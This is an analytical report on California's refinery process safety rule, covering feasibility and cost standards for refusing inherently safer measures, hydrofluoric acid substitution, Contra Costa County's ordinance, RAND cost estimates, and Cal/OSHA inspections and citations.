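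A refinery can avoid an expensive redesign more easily if the team never recommends one. This can happen without anyone giving an improper order, because managers choose most of the team and engineers know roughly what the budget allows. A team may drop an option because all its members expect management to reject it. The report then lists the measure as one the team analysed, and an inspector has no refusal to examine.

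Vague wording can have much the same effect. Chevron's 2009 team used the verb "consider" throughout, and a refinery can carry out a recommendation to "consider" better steel by holding a meeting. Under the present rule, a hazard controls team's recommendations must eliminate or reduce hazards, so a team that wrote this would not be doing its job. But management would have no reason to reject the recommendation and could record the work as complete.

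The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to how a refinery is behaving. A refinery whose teams ask for ambitious changes will have to reject some, so on paper it will look less compliant than one with timid teams and no refusals.

The team must recommend inherent safety measures as far as it can, so leaving out a feasible one is still a violation, but it is hard to prove. The Richmond fire prompted a shift in the burden of proof, so management must show that a measure is infeasible when it rejects the team's recommendation. That shift applies in full only to measures the team recommends. If the team leaves one out, Cal/OSHA has to notice the omission and prove that the measure was feasible.

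The rule gives employees some means of resisting this. One is the operator's seat on the team, which the union may fill if there is one. An operator chosen by the union is harder to pressure than one picked by his supervisor. Where there is no union, management must consult employees about how to select their representatives, but management sets the procedure.

One operator may still be outnumbered by engineers who know more about metallurgy and costs. The rule has no procedure for settling disagreements within a team and no provision for a dissenting report. Team members have a right to comment when management changes or rejects a recommendation, but this does not help a member whose colleagues would not make the recommendation.

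That member can instead submit a written hazard report, as any employee or contractor can, and the refinery must provide a way to do so anonymously. Management must respond in writing within 30 calendar days, and must promptly correct hazards that could cause death or serious physical harm. This is probably the best remedy the rule offers for a missing recommendation, because it requires a written response about the hazard. But management does not have to show that the measure the employee wanted is infeasible.

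Access to documents also helps employees and their representatives, who can compare the measures in a hazard controls report with those the team recommended and see which were left out. The documents don't give the reasons, and they may need an engineer's help to judge whether an omission was sensible. If they have signed a confidentiality agreement, they may be unable to show the report to outside experts. But Cal/OSHA can obtain the report itself, so an employee may only need to tell the agency which report to request.

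### Rules that stop closer to the analysis

California's refinery rule requires an unusual amount from a company after the hazard study is finished. The federal OSHA standard, the model for California's older rule for chemical facilities, requires employers to address a hazard analysis team's findings promptly, resolve the recommendations in good time and document how they did so. It does not require a ranked search for inherently safer options. Its text lists no grounds for refusal, although OSHA's guidance to inspectors includes some that resemble California's, such as factual error and infeasibility. Unlike California's rule, the guidance also allows an employer to decline a recommendation that is not necessary to protect workers, or to adopt an alternative that gives sufficient protection.

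New Jersey requires facilities that handle certain highly hazardous substances to review inherently safer technology. They must justify in writing any finding that an option is infeasible, but they do not have to install the feasible ones. New Jersey's rule is more demanding than California's in one respect, because a California team can leave out an option at that stage without explaining why.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved closer to California's approach in 2024 by amending its Risk Management Program, the federal rules for preventing accidental chemical releases. Certain refineries and chemical plants must analyse safer technologies and alternatives. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), some of them must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. Those facilities must then implement at least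 one practicable passive measure, or a combination of active or procedural measures that protects about as well.

A facility under the EPA rule can meet its duty to act with a single measure, even a dike or a thicker wall, which California ranks below both kinds of inherent safety. A California refinery, by contrast, must carry out each of its team's recommendations unless it can justify changing or refusing it.

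The EPA requirements may never take effect. The agency first required an analysis of safer technologies in 2017, but most of that rule never went into force, and it rescinded or modified many of the rule's provisions in 2019. The 2024 rule restored many of them. Facilities have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the safer-technology provisions, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In February 2026 the agency proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) presents the proposal as a way to cut burdens and avoid duplicate requirements.

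The proposal would remove the duty to implement a measure, and refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to analyse their existing processes for safer technologies. Instead, facilities in any industry would do an initial analysis when they designed a new process in the program's strictest tier. The National Law Review reports EPA's reason, that such studies work best at the design stage. That is true, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board made much the same point after the Richmond refinery fire, but a design-stage requirement would leave out plants like Richmond, whose dangerous pipe had been in place for decades. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) also lists the documentation of declined recommendations among the provisions the agency wants to change.

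EPA expects the changes to save industry roughly $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the federal regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website. The agency says it has no specific data showing that some of the current requirements reduce accidents. Such data would be hard to obtain for the safer-technology provisions because no facility has had to comply with them yet.

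The EPA extended the public comment period to 11 May 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates* (2026). After comments closed, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that it expected a final rule later in the year. On 24 September, the environmental law group Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, still described it as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Lawsuits over the earlier versions are mostly pending but dormant, and Sidley expects more when the agency finishes the rule, according to its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). California's refinery rule rests on the state's Labor Code, so a federal repeal would not remove it.

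## What counts as infeasible

A measure is feasible under the rule if it is "capable of being accomplished in a successful manner within a reasonable period of time". Whoever decides whether a measure is feasible must consider seven kinds of factor. The California Department of Industrial Relations publishes the list without examples, so the examples below are invented.

| Factor | An obstacle that could make a measure infeasible |
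|---|---|
| Health | A new chemical would give off fumes that protective equipment cannot keep out |
| Safety | New equipment would have to stand beside a furnace that could ignite a leak |
| Economic | A long shutdown for the work would leave the region short of fuel |
| Environmental | The new process would produce waste that nobody nearby can treat |
| Legal | A regulator has refused a permit for the work |
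| Social | Construction would force nearby families out of their homes |
| Technological | Nobody has made the process work outside a laboratory |

The definition sets no specific time or spending limit and gives no method for weighing the factors against each other. A manager could ask whether any of the factors, alone or together, would prevent the refinery from doing the work successfully. The manager could also weigh the measure's benefits against its drawbacks and call it infeasible because the benefits are too small to justify the trouble.

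Treating the factors as obstacles fits the rest of the rule better. "Capable of being accomplished" is about whether the refinery can do something, and a measure can be possible without being worthwhile. If management could also weigh benefits, it could refuse a measure because an accident is unlikely, which is not among the grounds for refusal. Still, it would be odd if health and safety only counted against a safety measure. They may also affect how much effort is reasonable. Six years is arguably too long to spend on a slightly better valve but acceptable for removing a chemical that could kill a whole shift.

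A "reasonable period of time" must also be able to extend past the rule's ordinary deadlines. If missing a deadline made a measure infeasible, the rule's provisions for late work would apply to almost nothing. Slow work is therefore normally a reason to delay a measure, and management would need a further reason to refuse it.

Technological objections are probably the easiest to check, because the team has to look for measures "achieved in practice" elsewhere, and another plant may already have made the change. In 2020 the Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), the refiners' trade association, petitioned the Standards Board to limit how far away teams must look. Nelmida (2021), a safety engineer on the board's staff, called a geographical limit arbitrary in *Petition File No. 584 Board Staff Evaluation*, but accepted that "achieved in practice" needed clarifying. A Los Angeles refinery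 would struggle to call a process unworkable if plants abroad had run it for years, but it could reasonably dispute whether use at one small plant counts as "achieved in practice".

### How much company cost needs

When management refuses a recommendation as infeasible, its decision "shall not be based solely on cost". Management can still consider cost, because the definition includes economic factors, but it needs another reason too. The rule does not specify how strong that reason has to be.

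Suppose a team recommends an $80 million redesign, and management refuses because of the price and because the work would bring extra trucks past the refinery gate for three weeks. Read literally, the clause allows this, since management has given two reasons. But nearly every construction project causes some inconvenience. If three weeks of traffic were enough, a refinery could always cite a second reason, and the clause would never prevent a refusal over price.

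The word "solely" suggests that cost may contribute to a refusal. If an inspector insisted that the second reason be strong enough without the cost, cost would never make any difference, and the Standards Board could simply have barred refineries from considering it.

A more sensible test is to take away the other reason and ask whether management would still have refused. If it would have turned down an $80 million redesign even without the trucks, the refusal is based solely on cost. Suppose instead that only one plant has ever used the new design, and has had trouble keeping it running. Management might have paid $80 million for a proven design, or tried an unproven one for $5 million, so both the technical doubt and the price matter to the decision. The rule doesn't set out this test, but the test gives effect to both "economic" and "solely".

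Some reasons given in addition to cost are themselves costs. A refinery short of trained staff can pay for contractors, and one that needs an extra shutdown loses money from lost production. In its 2016 explanation, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board referred to "the cost alone of implementing a recommendation", which might mean only the price of doing the work. A refinery could then argue that a wider economic effect, such as a regional fuel shortage, doesn't count as a cost. That seems fair for harm to other people, but less convincing for the refinery's own lost sales, which are part of what the measure costs its owner.

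The hardest case is a refinery that would have to close because it could not afford the work. Its owner could say with some justification that the measure is not "capable of being accomplished". But the reason is still cost, so on a literal reading the owner could not refuse to do it. The owner might add that the town would lose several hundred jobs, which is a social factor. An inspector would then have to decide whether the job losses are a separate reason or just a consequence of the cost, and the rule gives little guidance on that.

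The California Environmental Quality Act, under which public agencies consider less damaging alternatives before approving a project, defines "feasible" in almost the same terms as the refinery rule, but does not mention health and safety. State courts have held that, under the Act, a higher price or a lower profit makes an alternative infeasible only if the loss is severe enough to make the project impractical. The refinery rule looks stricter, because it has no exception for severe costs. The court decisions may be more useful as a guide to the evidence management should produce when it relies on cost as one of several reasons.

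### What the agencies have explained

The Standards Board said in 2016 that it had defined "feasible" to clarify which factors a refinery may consider. It wrote that teams rejecting a recommendation must assess "a range of issues" by taking all seven factors into account, and that cost alone is not a sufficient basis for rejection. This suggests that a refinery should need a substantial second reason, since a token one would hardly reflect a range of issues. But the board gave no example of a second reason that would be sufficient alongside cost.

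The rule bans decisions based only on cost where it lists management's grounds for refusal, but it does not repeat the ban in its instructions to the team. A team might therefore think it could leave out an expensive redesign on price alone. The board's explanation refers to teams, so the board evidently expected them to consider more than price, but the explanation does not have the force of the rule.

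After public comments on the companion rule, Cal OES reworded several definitions in February 2017, including "major change" and "process", but its list of changes does not include "feasible". Refiners do not seem to have made the word a priority later either. The 2020 petition that Nelmida reviewed asked for changes to four parts of the refinery rule, including the ranking of controls, but not to the definition of "feasible" or the clause on cost. Refiners may have been fairly comfortable with a flexible word, since their own managers are the first to apply it.

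WSPA had already sued over the rule in state and federal court in July 2019. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists a settlement agreement and the dismissal of both suits in September 2024, so neither case produced a judgment on what the two phrases mean. If Cal/OSHA cited a refinery for an unjustified refusal and the refinery appealed, the state's Occupational Safety and Health Appeals Board would have to interpret the phrases. Its decision would carry more weight than a staff evaluation or an explanation written before the rule took effect.

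### Four refusals

Suppose a team recommends replacing a corroding line with better steel, and management refuses because the work would cost $30 million, more than the unit's maintenance budget for two years. The refusal fails because it rests on cost alone, and comparing the price with the budget doesn't add a second reason. Management could look for a less expensive measure that ranks at least as high, or accept the recommendation and plan the spending around the next turnaround.

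At another unit, a team wants a larger vessel so that the process can run at lower pressure, and management replies that there is no physical space. This refusal can be valid, but management has to demonstrate the problem in writing, with drawings that show the vessel's size, the clearance it requires and whatever is in the way. If the obstacle is an unused warehouse, the refinery can demolish it, so the objection is about cost rather than space. If the obstacle is another unit full of flammable liquid, moving that unit might mean rebuilding much of the refinery, and squeezing the vessel in next to it could create a new fire hazard.

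Even if the team was right to reject the vessel for lack of space, a smaller one might fit on the plot and lower the pressure by half as much. The team had to reduce the hazard "to the greatest extent feasible", so it should have considered the smaller vessel too.

Suppose the larger vessel fits, but the refinery needs an air permit that would take four years. The wait is a good reason for management to miss the deadline, but not to refuse the work. If management has never applied for the permit, it also has little evidence of how long approval would take. Management could refuse if the air regulator had denied the permit, because the refinery could not legally do the work. A 15-year wait might also justify refusal, since few people would call that a reasonable period.

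The last refusal concerns a substitute that removes one hazard and adds another. A team recommends that the refinery treat its cooling water with liquid bleach instead of chlorine gas. Management refuses because bleach gives off chlorine if someone mixes it with acid. The refusal fails because the refinery can control this hazard by storing the two chemicals apart and using fittings that don't connect to the wrong tank, and the change would still make the plant safer. The refusal would pass if the substitute were, say, a highly flammable liquid that had to stand beside a furnace, and the refinery could show that no safeguard would make up for the added fire danger.

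WSPA's 2020 petition asked for guidance on this kind of conflict, which refiners also cite against a fixed ranking. Nelmida answered that the rule already deals with it, because the team should describe a measure's drawbacks in its recommendation and management can then accept, change or reject it as usual. He did not explain which ground for rejection would apply. Infeasibility seems to be the only one that fits, because the team's analysis contains no factual error and the recommendation is clearly relevant to process safety. The definition also supports this because it covers both health and safety.

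Under the rule, a substitution that adds a hazard also counts as a major change, so it needs its own analysis before anyone makes the switch. A vague worry about new hazards is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a substitution.

### Hydrofluoric acid in Southern California

All four of these objections arise in a single decision about hydrofluoric acid. Some refineries use it as the catalyst in alkylation, a process that joins small hydrocarbon molecules into a high-octane component of gasoline. The acid causes deep burns and can poison the body through the skin. It also boils at about 67°F, so a leak on a warm day can form a toxic cloud that drifts beyond the refinery. Two Los Angeles-area refineries, in Torrance and Wilmington, have used the acid with an additive that is supposed to keep more of it liquid if it escapes.

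On 18 February 2015, hydrocarbon vapour exploded inside a pollution-control device at the Torrance refinery, which ExxonMobil then owned. A piece of debris weighing about 40 tons landed within a few feet of equipment that held hydrofluoric acid, but none of the acid escaped. The explosion started outside the alkylation unit, which used the acid as a catalyst, so a team studying leaks from the acid's own pipes and pumps could easily have missed the danger. A catalyst that could not form a toxic cloud would have protected the refinery's neighbours from one even if nobody had thought of flying debris.

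Sulfuric acid is the established alternative to hydrofluoric acid, and refineries in California and elsewhere have used it for decades. It can burn workers badly, but it stays liquid at ordinary temperatures and does not form the same kind of drifting cloud. Some refineries use newer alternatives. Chevron has converted an alkylation unit in Salt Lake City from hydrofluoric acid to an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at low temperature, and a refinery in Shandong, China, has used a solid catalyst since 2015.

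The Standards Board used this substitution as an example in 2016. It wrote that sulfuric acid "may be preferred" but is itself highly hazardous, so a refinery that switches must study how its employees will handle it and provide suitable safeguards, procedures and protective equipment. Because the board expected refineries to control the new hazard, a refinery that refused sulfuric acid only because it burns people would have a weak case.

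The switch's place in the ranking is less clear. The rule's example of a first order measure is a non-toxic replacement, but sulfuric acid is still hazardous. A team could call the switch first order because it eliminates the hazard of a toxic cloud, or second order because it makes the hazard of a strong acid less severe. The choice matters less here than it did for chromium steel, because the team must recommend a feasible measure of either order.

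A refinery would fail if it argued that sulfuric acid was technologically infeasible, because so many refineries use it. The argument would be more credible against the newer catalysts, which have a much shorter record at full scale. Space and permits are more serious problems. A refinery cannot refill a hydrofluoric acid unit with sulfuric acid, which needs different reactors and refrigeration. The sulfuric acid process also uses up far more acid, so the refinery has to truck the spent acid away or build a plant to regenerate it. Both options affect the neighbours, and a regeneration plant would need land and an air permit.

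Refiners have put the cost of conversion in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost alone would not justify a refusal to convert, but a refinery could have other substantial reasons. If it had no room for new reactors, its refusal might well be valid. If it had room but faced a long wait for permits, it would have a reason to convert later, with interim safeguards until then. People outside the refinery need a site plan and a realistic permit schedule to tell which is the case.

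The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator, considered phasing out the acid after the Torrance explosion. In September 2019 its board decided against a ban and accepted offers from the two refineries to add more protective equipment. That decision did not settle whether substitution is feasible under the refinery rule, because the district was using its own powers over air pollution and did not have to follow the rule's ranking. Equipment that detects a leak or sprays water on it is an active safeguard, so under the rule management could not offer it in place of a feasible substitute that the team had recommended. The lack of a ban does not make substitution infeasible either, since the law still allows a refinery to switch.

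Both refineries should have completed a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis of their alkylation units by October 2022. If they complied, each has a report in which a team considered replacing the acid. The rule does not require refineries to publish these reports and gives people living nearby no right to see them.

An inspector asking why the acid was still in use would first have to find out whether the team had recommended replacing it. If it had, management should have either a written refusal that gives reasons beyond cost or a documented plan for replacing the acid. If it had not, the inspector would have to determine from site plans and permit records whether replacing it was feasible.

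## What refineries have done under the rule

By October 2022, California's refineries should have completed a first hierarchy of hazard controls analysis of every process. They do not publish these analyses, so most public evidence of how they have applied the rule is indirect. The best evidence comes from Contra Costa County, home of the Richmond refinery, which required refineries to look for inherently safer options long before the state did.

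### Meeting the timetable

The first half of these analyses was due by October 2020. The five-yearly updates to that half were due by October 2025, and updates to the rest are due by October 2027.

In 2025 the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board wrote that the refineries "have come into compliance" with the rule. It did not say how many analyses the refineries had finished on time, and the phrase could include a refinery that missed both deadlines and caught up later. Cal/OSHA could find the number by asking each refinery for its reports, but it does not seem to have published a count.

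Even full compliance with the first deadline might not mean much, because the timetable counts all processes equally, however dangerous they are. A refinery could apparently have analysed its simpler units by October 2020 and left the crude unit until 2022. The first deadline also fell during the pandemic, when it was harder to bring operators and engineers together for long meetings.

Some redesigns from the first round of analyses may not be in place yet. If a team finished its analysis in October 2022, the refinery had until April 2025 to do any work that didn't require a shutdown. Work that required a shutdown could wait for the unit's next turnaround, which might be as late as 2027 if its turnarounds were spaced like those at Richmond.

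### How a team works through a unit

Refiners and their consultants appear to have published little about how they do a hazard controls analysis. They have described the studies that feed into it, and a hazard controls team probably works much like the teams that do those studies.

Tia and colleagues describe a method for damage reviews in which the usual hazard analysis team first works through several sections of the plant while a scribe records the discussion in a standard spreadsheet. Inspectors and corrosion specialists then join the team to review the same sections for damage only. They need the inspection history, corrosion control plans and diagrams of which metals the plant uses where. An industry handbook lists more than 70 kinds of damage, but the list is incomplete.

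This arrangement saves the specialists from sitting through weeks of discussion about pumps and valves. A hazard controls team could use the same spreadsheet to list the possible measures for each serious hazard, from first-order measures down to procedures. But the team might fill in every box without thinking hard about any of them, as Chevron's team did with the county checklist in 2009.

The search for measures used elsewhere is harder to plan. A team must look at "related industrial sectors" as well as refining, and Nelmida found no definition of that phrase in the rule or in the federal regulations he checked. One team might stop at petrochemical plants, while another might include any factory that handles hot, flammable liquids, which would take longer but probably turn up more options.

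### Contra Costa County's ordinance

Contra Costa County adopted its Industrial Safety Ordinance in December 1998, after several serious accidents at local refineries and chemical plants. In 2001, Richmond passed its own version, which covers the Chevron refinery. County engineers administer both. According to Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022), the state's two refinery rules are based on the county ordinance. The report covers three refineries and three chemical plants.

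The ordinance requires less of refineries than the state rule does, because they only have to consider inherently safer systems. But since 2000, according to Contra Costa Health, it has also required them to document in detail why a system is impractical. The state rule doesn't require this for measures that the team leaves out of its recommendations.

In 2009, Richmond's version already included the same requirement to give reasons, but it did not ensure that Chevron's team gave good ones. The team answered a question about corrosion-resistant materials by citing the thickness of the pipe wall.

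Each year the plants report which measures they have adopted. The refineries reported these for July 2020 to June 2021, a period that includes the state's first deadline:

| Refinery | Inherent | Passive | Active | Procedural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips 66, Rodeo | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Martinez Refining Company | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Chevron, Richmond | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
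| All three | 6 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 36 |

Only six of the 36 measures were inherent. Phillips 66 changed the chemicals in a process twice and took equipment out of service twice, and Chevron redesigned equipment twice. The county lists all 36 as "inherently safer systems", including ten procedural changes at Martinez that the state rule would put in its lowest rank.

These figures support only limited conclusions. A new alarm counts as much as a new chemical, although the chemical might protect far more people. Refineries can add alarms and rewrite procedures every month but rarely get a chance to redesign a process. After two decades under the ordinance, they may also have already made the easiest inherent changes. Some of the measures may be ordinary upkeep, since the passive ones at Martinez consisted of repairing, replacing or adding equipment.

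The labels are also open to dispute. Air Products, which runs a plant at the Martinez refinery, reported a change of metal in its equipment as a passive measure, but better steel arguably counts as a second order measure under the state rule.

The county's summary lists the measures that plants adopted but not the ones they judged impractical, so it doesn't show how often plants rejected measures or why. Residents can still read each plant's safety plan, which the county places in local libraries, and comment on the county's preliminary audit findings, though the state's refinery rule gives them neither right.

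County engineers audit each plant at least once every three years. During the pandemic they did this remotely, by reviewing shared files, interviewing staff by video and watching them search the plant's databases, but they could not walk through procedures with the operators. The department spent about 2,668 staff hours on the two ordinances during the reporting period, roughly 445 hours per plant. It took no legal action and imposed no penalties. That could mean plants corrected problems when asked, or that the county was reluctant to punish them.

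The county still considers the ordinance useful. In September 2024, its supervisors extended the ordinance to more facilities that store large amounts of flammable liquid, according to Contra Costa Health's *Contra Costa Board of Supervisors Expands Industrial Safety Ordinance* (2024).

### What the state expected the rule to cost

Before the Standards Board adopted the rule, two state agencies sponsored a study of its costs and benefits by the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Gonzales, Gulden and colleagues interviewed staff from all 12 refiners in the state for the study, *Cost–Benefit Analysis of Proposed California Oil and Gas Refinery Regulations* (2016), then had them complete a detailed written questionnaire. The researchers largely accepted the refiners' figures, after removing the cost of safety work the companies were already doing.

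The reported costs came to about $58 million a year, or nearly $5 million per refinery. If refiners passed all of this on to drivers, gasoline would cost about 0.4 cents more per gallon, or $2 more a year for the average adult.

Adjusted for size, the refiners' highest estimate was 20 times the lowest, although ten of the 12 were fairly close together. Gonzales and colleagues attributed most of the variation to different interpretations of the rule rather than to differences between the plants. They applied the second-lowest and second-highest estimates to the whole industry to get a range of $20 million to $183 million a year.

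One company expected high start-up costs from the safeguard protection analysis, the study of how well existing protections work. If the company was right, costs in the first five years could be 20 times the estimate for later years. The researchers left the company's expected costs out of their main figures because they thought the other refiners had read the rule correctly.

Refiners also feared that the word "feasible" could force them to make very expensive repairs. The researchers replied that the definition lets a refinery consider economic factors.

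To estimate the rule's benefits, the study used the accidents at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez in 1999, at Richmond in 2012 and at Torrance in 2015, all of which had severely disrupted the state's fuel supply. The researchers estimated that the Torrance accident alone cost drivers $2.4 billion in higher prices and shrank the state's economy by $6.9 billion, assuming a six-month outage. They averaged losses from such accidents over 16 years to get an expected loss of $800 million a year.

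They then worked out how much safer refineries would have to become for the rule to pay for itself. Dividing $58 million by $800 million gives about 7.3 percent. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Expected annual loss without the rule | Risk reduction needed at low cost | At the refiners' estimate | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10.0% | 29.0% | 91.7% |
| $400 million | 5.0% | 14.5% | 45.9% |
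| $800 million | 2.5% | 7.3% | 22.9% |
| $1.6 billion | 1.3% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

This is a break-even figure, not a prediction that the rule will make refineries 7.3 percent safer. It is cautious in some ways, because the researchers left out smaller accidents and put no monetary value on several other harms, such as damage to air quality. They assumed the rule would make accidents less frequent but no less severe.

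The study also helps explain why refiners might underinvest in safety if left alone. Each accident cost the refiner at least $220 million on average. The companies would not share all their repair costs, so the true figure may be higher, but $220 million is far below the loss to the wider economy. A refiner could sensibly reject a redesign that would not pay for itself, even if it was well worth the money to the state.

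The industry-wide cost estimate of $58 million a year probably assumes few large redesigns, although the study was meant to include the cost of installing inherently safer systems. If one refinery spent $300 million to replace hydrofluoric acid, that would equal about five years of the estimated costs. Several conversions of that size under the rule would make the estimate much too low, though the benefits might also be larger.

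Refiners based their answers on a draft from May 2015. Under the draft, a team had to explain in writing why any inherent safety measure it did not recommend was infeasible. The final 2017 rule dropped this requirement.

The state's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* relied on the RAND study, so it is not independent evidence. Neither the refiners nor the state appears to have published the rule's actual cost since 2017. In 2025 the Standards Board estimated that its proposed amendments would cost all 11 refineries a total of $21,260.80, but that figure covers only updates to procedures and training materials.

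### Whether refineries became safer

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board wrote in 2025 that compliance had brought "significant improvements in safety performance", but that refineries still had significant upsets. It cited no accident figures for either claim. Refineries in Martinez and El Segundo had large fires that year.

Some evidence from before the state rule comes from Contra Costa. Gonzales and colleagues found that refineries under the local ordinances had significantly fewer major incidents and a substantially lower rate of worker deaths than other California refineries. They used the ordinance as a stand-in for the proposed rule and thought a 7.3 percent improvement "quite attainable".

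That comparison is encouraging, but it covers only a few refineries, which differ in owner, equipment and age as well as regulation. Two of the three accidents behind the $800 million figure also happened in Contra Costa County. The Avon accident came in the ordinance's first year, too early to be much evidence of how well the ordinance works. The Richmond fire is stronger evidence against it, because the city's version of the ordinance had applied there for about a decade.

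Contra Costa Health Services reports that major chemical accidents in the county have become less severe since 1999, with a few exceptions. It recorded one such accident at a plant under Richmond's ordinance in February 2021 and none at plants under the county's ordinance during the same reporting period. The department classifies the accidents and also runs the programme, so an outside review would be more convincing.

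Severe accidents are too rare statewide for a simple before-and-after comparison. Three in 16 years is about 0.19 a year. If that rate had stayed the same and accidents were independent, California would have had an 18 percent chance of getting through the rule's first nine years without one. If the rule had cut the risk by 7.3 percent, the chance would have been 21 percent. Nine years without a severe accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the rule had paid for itself, and a single severe accident would not show that it had failed.

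Closures make the comparison harder. If one of 12 equally dangerous refineries closes, the state should expect about 8 percent fewer accidents even if the other 11 are no safer. That is slightly more than the reduction the rule needs to break even. Phillips 66 announced in 2024 that it would close its Los Angeles refinery, and Valero announced in 2025 that it planned to stop refining at Benicia. Dividing accidents by the number of refineries or by the amount of oil they process would help, but a plant that is about to close may spend less on maintenance.

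Some refineries stop being covered by the rule without closing. Marathon stopped refining petroleum at its Martinez plant in 2020 and converted it to make diesel from fats and vegetable oils. The refinery rule covers only petroleum, so the converted plant moved back to the older, weaker standard, as Wilson, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Petition No. 601 to Amend Title 8 Section 5189.1*. In November 2023, a release of flammable liquid there critically burned a worker. The union representing most of the state's refinery workers blamed poor maintenance, which it said began when managers stopped following the refinery rule.

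If the state counts accidents only at plants under the rule, it will miss this one, but if it counts them at every fuel plant, it will count against the rule an accident at a plant the rule no longer covers. Wilson and colleagues, who work for Cal/OSHA, recommended extending the rule to renewable fuel refineries because the main hazards are nearly identical. That would protect the workers and make the accident figures easier to compare over time.

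Other changes happened alongside the rule. Cal/OSHA more than doubled its specialist staff between the Richmond fire and 2017, and a 2013 state law required refineries to use contractors with trained construction workers. Chevron pleaded no contest to six criminal charges over the fire and spent three and a half years on probation. Any of these could have made refineries safer even if no refinery had done a hazard controls analysis.

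Smaller events would be a better guide to safety than disasters because there are more of them. Leaks, overdue inspections and emergency shutdowns can reveal a trend within a few years, and plants in Contra Costa already report four common safety indicators to the county. The state could publish similar figures for every refinery, along with how many inherent safety measures each team recommended and how many the refinery installed. It would still have to interpret leak counts carefully, since a refinery that encourages workers to report small leaks may record more of them while becoming safer.

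## Inspection, citations and penalties

Cal/OSHA enforces the rule largely by reviewing refineries' own documents. An inspector has to ask for the documents, know what they should contain and be ready to argue with the refinery's engineers.

### Checking the paperwork

An inspector can use a refinery's records to check what became of a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis. The refinery must keep the report, however old it is, and attach proof of each completed corrective action. For every other recommendation, the records should contain a completion date that has not passed, a written reason for delay, or a written refusal or substitution with the team's comments. If a recommendation has none of these, the inspector can tell without engineering judgement that the refinery has broken the rule.

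A refusal that looks complete is harder to challenge. If management claims that a larger vessel won't fit, the inspector has to inspect the unit in person and may need a process engineer's help to judge whether a different layout would work.

Cal/OSHA may be too late to cite an old refusal. It issues citations within six months of a violation, according to the California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025). If management wrongly refused a redesign in 2022 and an inspector first read the refusal in 2026, the refinery could argue that the violation ended years ago. Cal/OSHA could reply that the violation continues for as long as the redesign is missing. Cal/OSHA's argument seems stronger, but the refinery rule does not settle the question.

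Refineries also have to audit their own compliance every three years. The auditor can be an employee of the refinery, but needs expertise in the requirements and must consult operators who know each process. The refinery only has to keep its three most recent audit reports. It could therefore discard an audit report that criticised a refusal after nine years, while the hazard-control report stayed on file.

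Local agencies also inspect these refineries, but they enforce the companion rule and cannot issue Cal/OSHA citations.

### The refinery unit

Refineries have paid for their own inspectors since 2013 through a yearly charge. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR Releases Status Report on Process Safety Management Regulatory Oversight* describes this charge as independent of the state's General Fund, so a tight state budget should not by itself shrink the inspection unit. Cal/OSHA works out how much funding the programme needs by 1 September each year, under the California Code of Regulations' *Determination of the Annual Process Safety Management Program Assessment*.

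In early 2020, the unit's manager, Clyde Trombettas, listed its 42 positions in *PSM Update*. They included ten inspectors for refineries and 16 for about 1,940 chemical plants. Each inspector's training totaled 768 hours, including 120 on the refinery rule and 40 on inherent safety and the hierarchy of controls.

In 2019, the unit completed 22 refinery inspections. Five were planned, four took place during turnarounds and five were of contractors. The others followed complaints, accidents and referrals from other agencies. For 2020, Trombettas wanted eight planned inspections and at least four during turnarounds. At that rate, each of the 14 refineries he counted would have a planned inspection every 21 months on average.

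It is less clear how thorough these inspections are. When the state adopted the rule in 2017, Cal/OSHA said that four or five inspectors spent more than 2,000 hours on each planned inspection, according to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA OKs tough new refinery safety regulation*. But Trombettas recorded only 2,627 hours for all five planned inspections in 2019, or about 525 each. An unexplained asterisk next to the 2,627 total may mean it is incomplete, and elsewhere he gave 1,200 hours as the standard.

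A long inspection can lead a refinery to make safety improvements even without a citation. Inspectors spent 2,800 hours on an inspection of the Torrance refinery that began in July 2017 and concentrated on the hydrofluoric acid unit. In response, the refinery assigned a special team to improve its safeguards, and Trombettas wrote that the new ones exceeded what Cal/OSHA could have required. However, the refinery went on using the acid.

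Cal/OSHA as a whole has been short of staff. The California State Auditor found that 32 percent of its positions were vacant in the 2023–24 fiscal year, with a higher rate in the enforcement branch. Nearly all of the 24 regional and district managers the auditor's staff interviewed said they would have inspected more workplaces, and more thoroughly, with adequate staffing.

The refinery unit may be better off than the rest of the agency because fees from refineries fund it. But its positions may still be hard to fill, because people who can assess a refinery redesign probably have better-paid options in the industry. If the unit had the same vacancy rate as the agency, it would have about seven refinery inspectors instead of ten.

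According to *The Sad Decline in Cal/OSHA's Worker Protection* (2026), on-site inspections now make up less than half of Cal/OSHA's enforcement actions, compared with 75 percent thirty years ago. These figures cover all industries, and refineries get more attention than most. Cal/OSHA policy sends every accident in refinery operations to the specialist unit instead of an ordinary district office. An inspector working from an office can find that a refusal is missing, but can't easily test a claim about physical space.

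### Citations under the rule

Employers received 167 citations under the refinery rule from 2018 to mid-April 2026, according to federal enforcement data, with penalties totaling about $759,000, or about $4,500 per citation. The tally's title, *29 CFR 5189.1*, is misleading because the section is in California's code, not the federal one. Annual citations ranged from five in 2021 to 33 in 2025, and annual penalties peaked at $234,535 in 2020. Some of these amounts may still change, and others already include reductions that employers won in settlements or on appeal.

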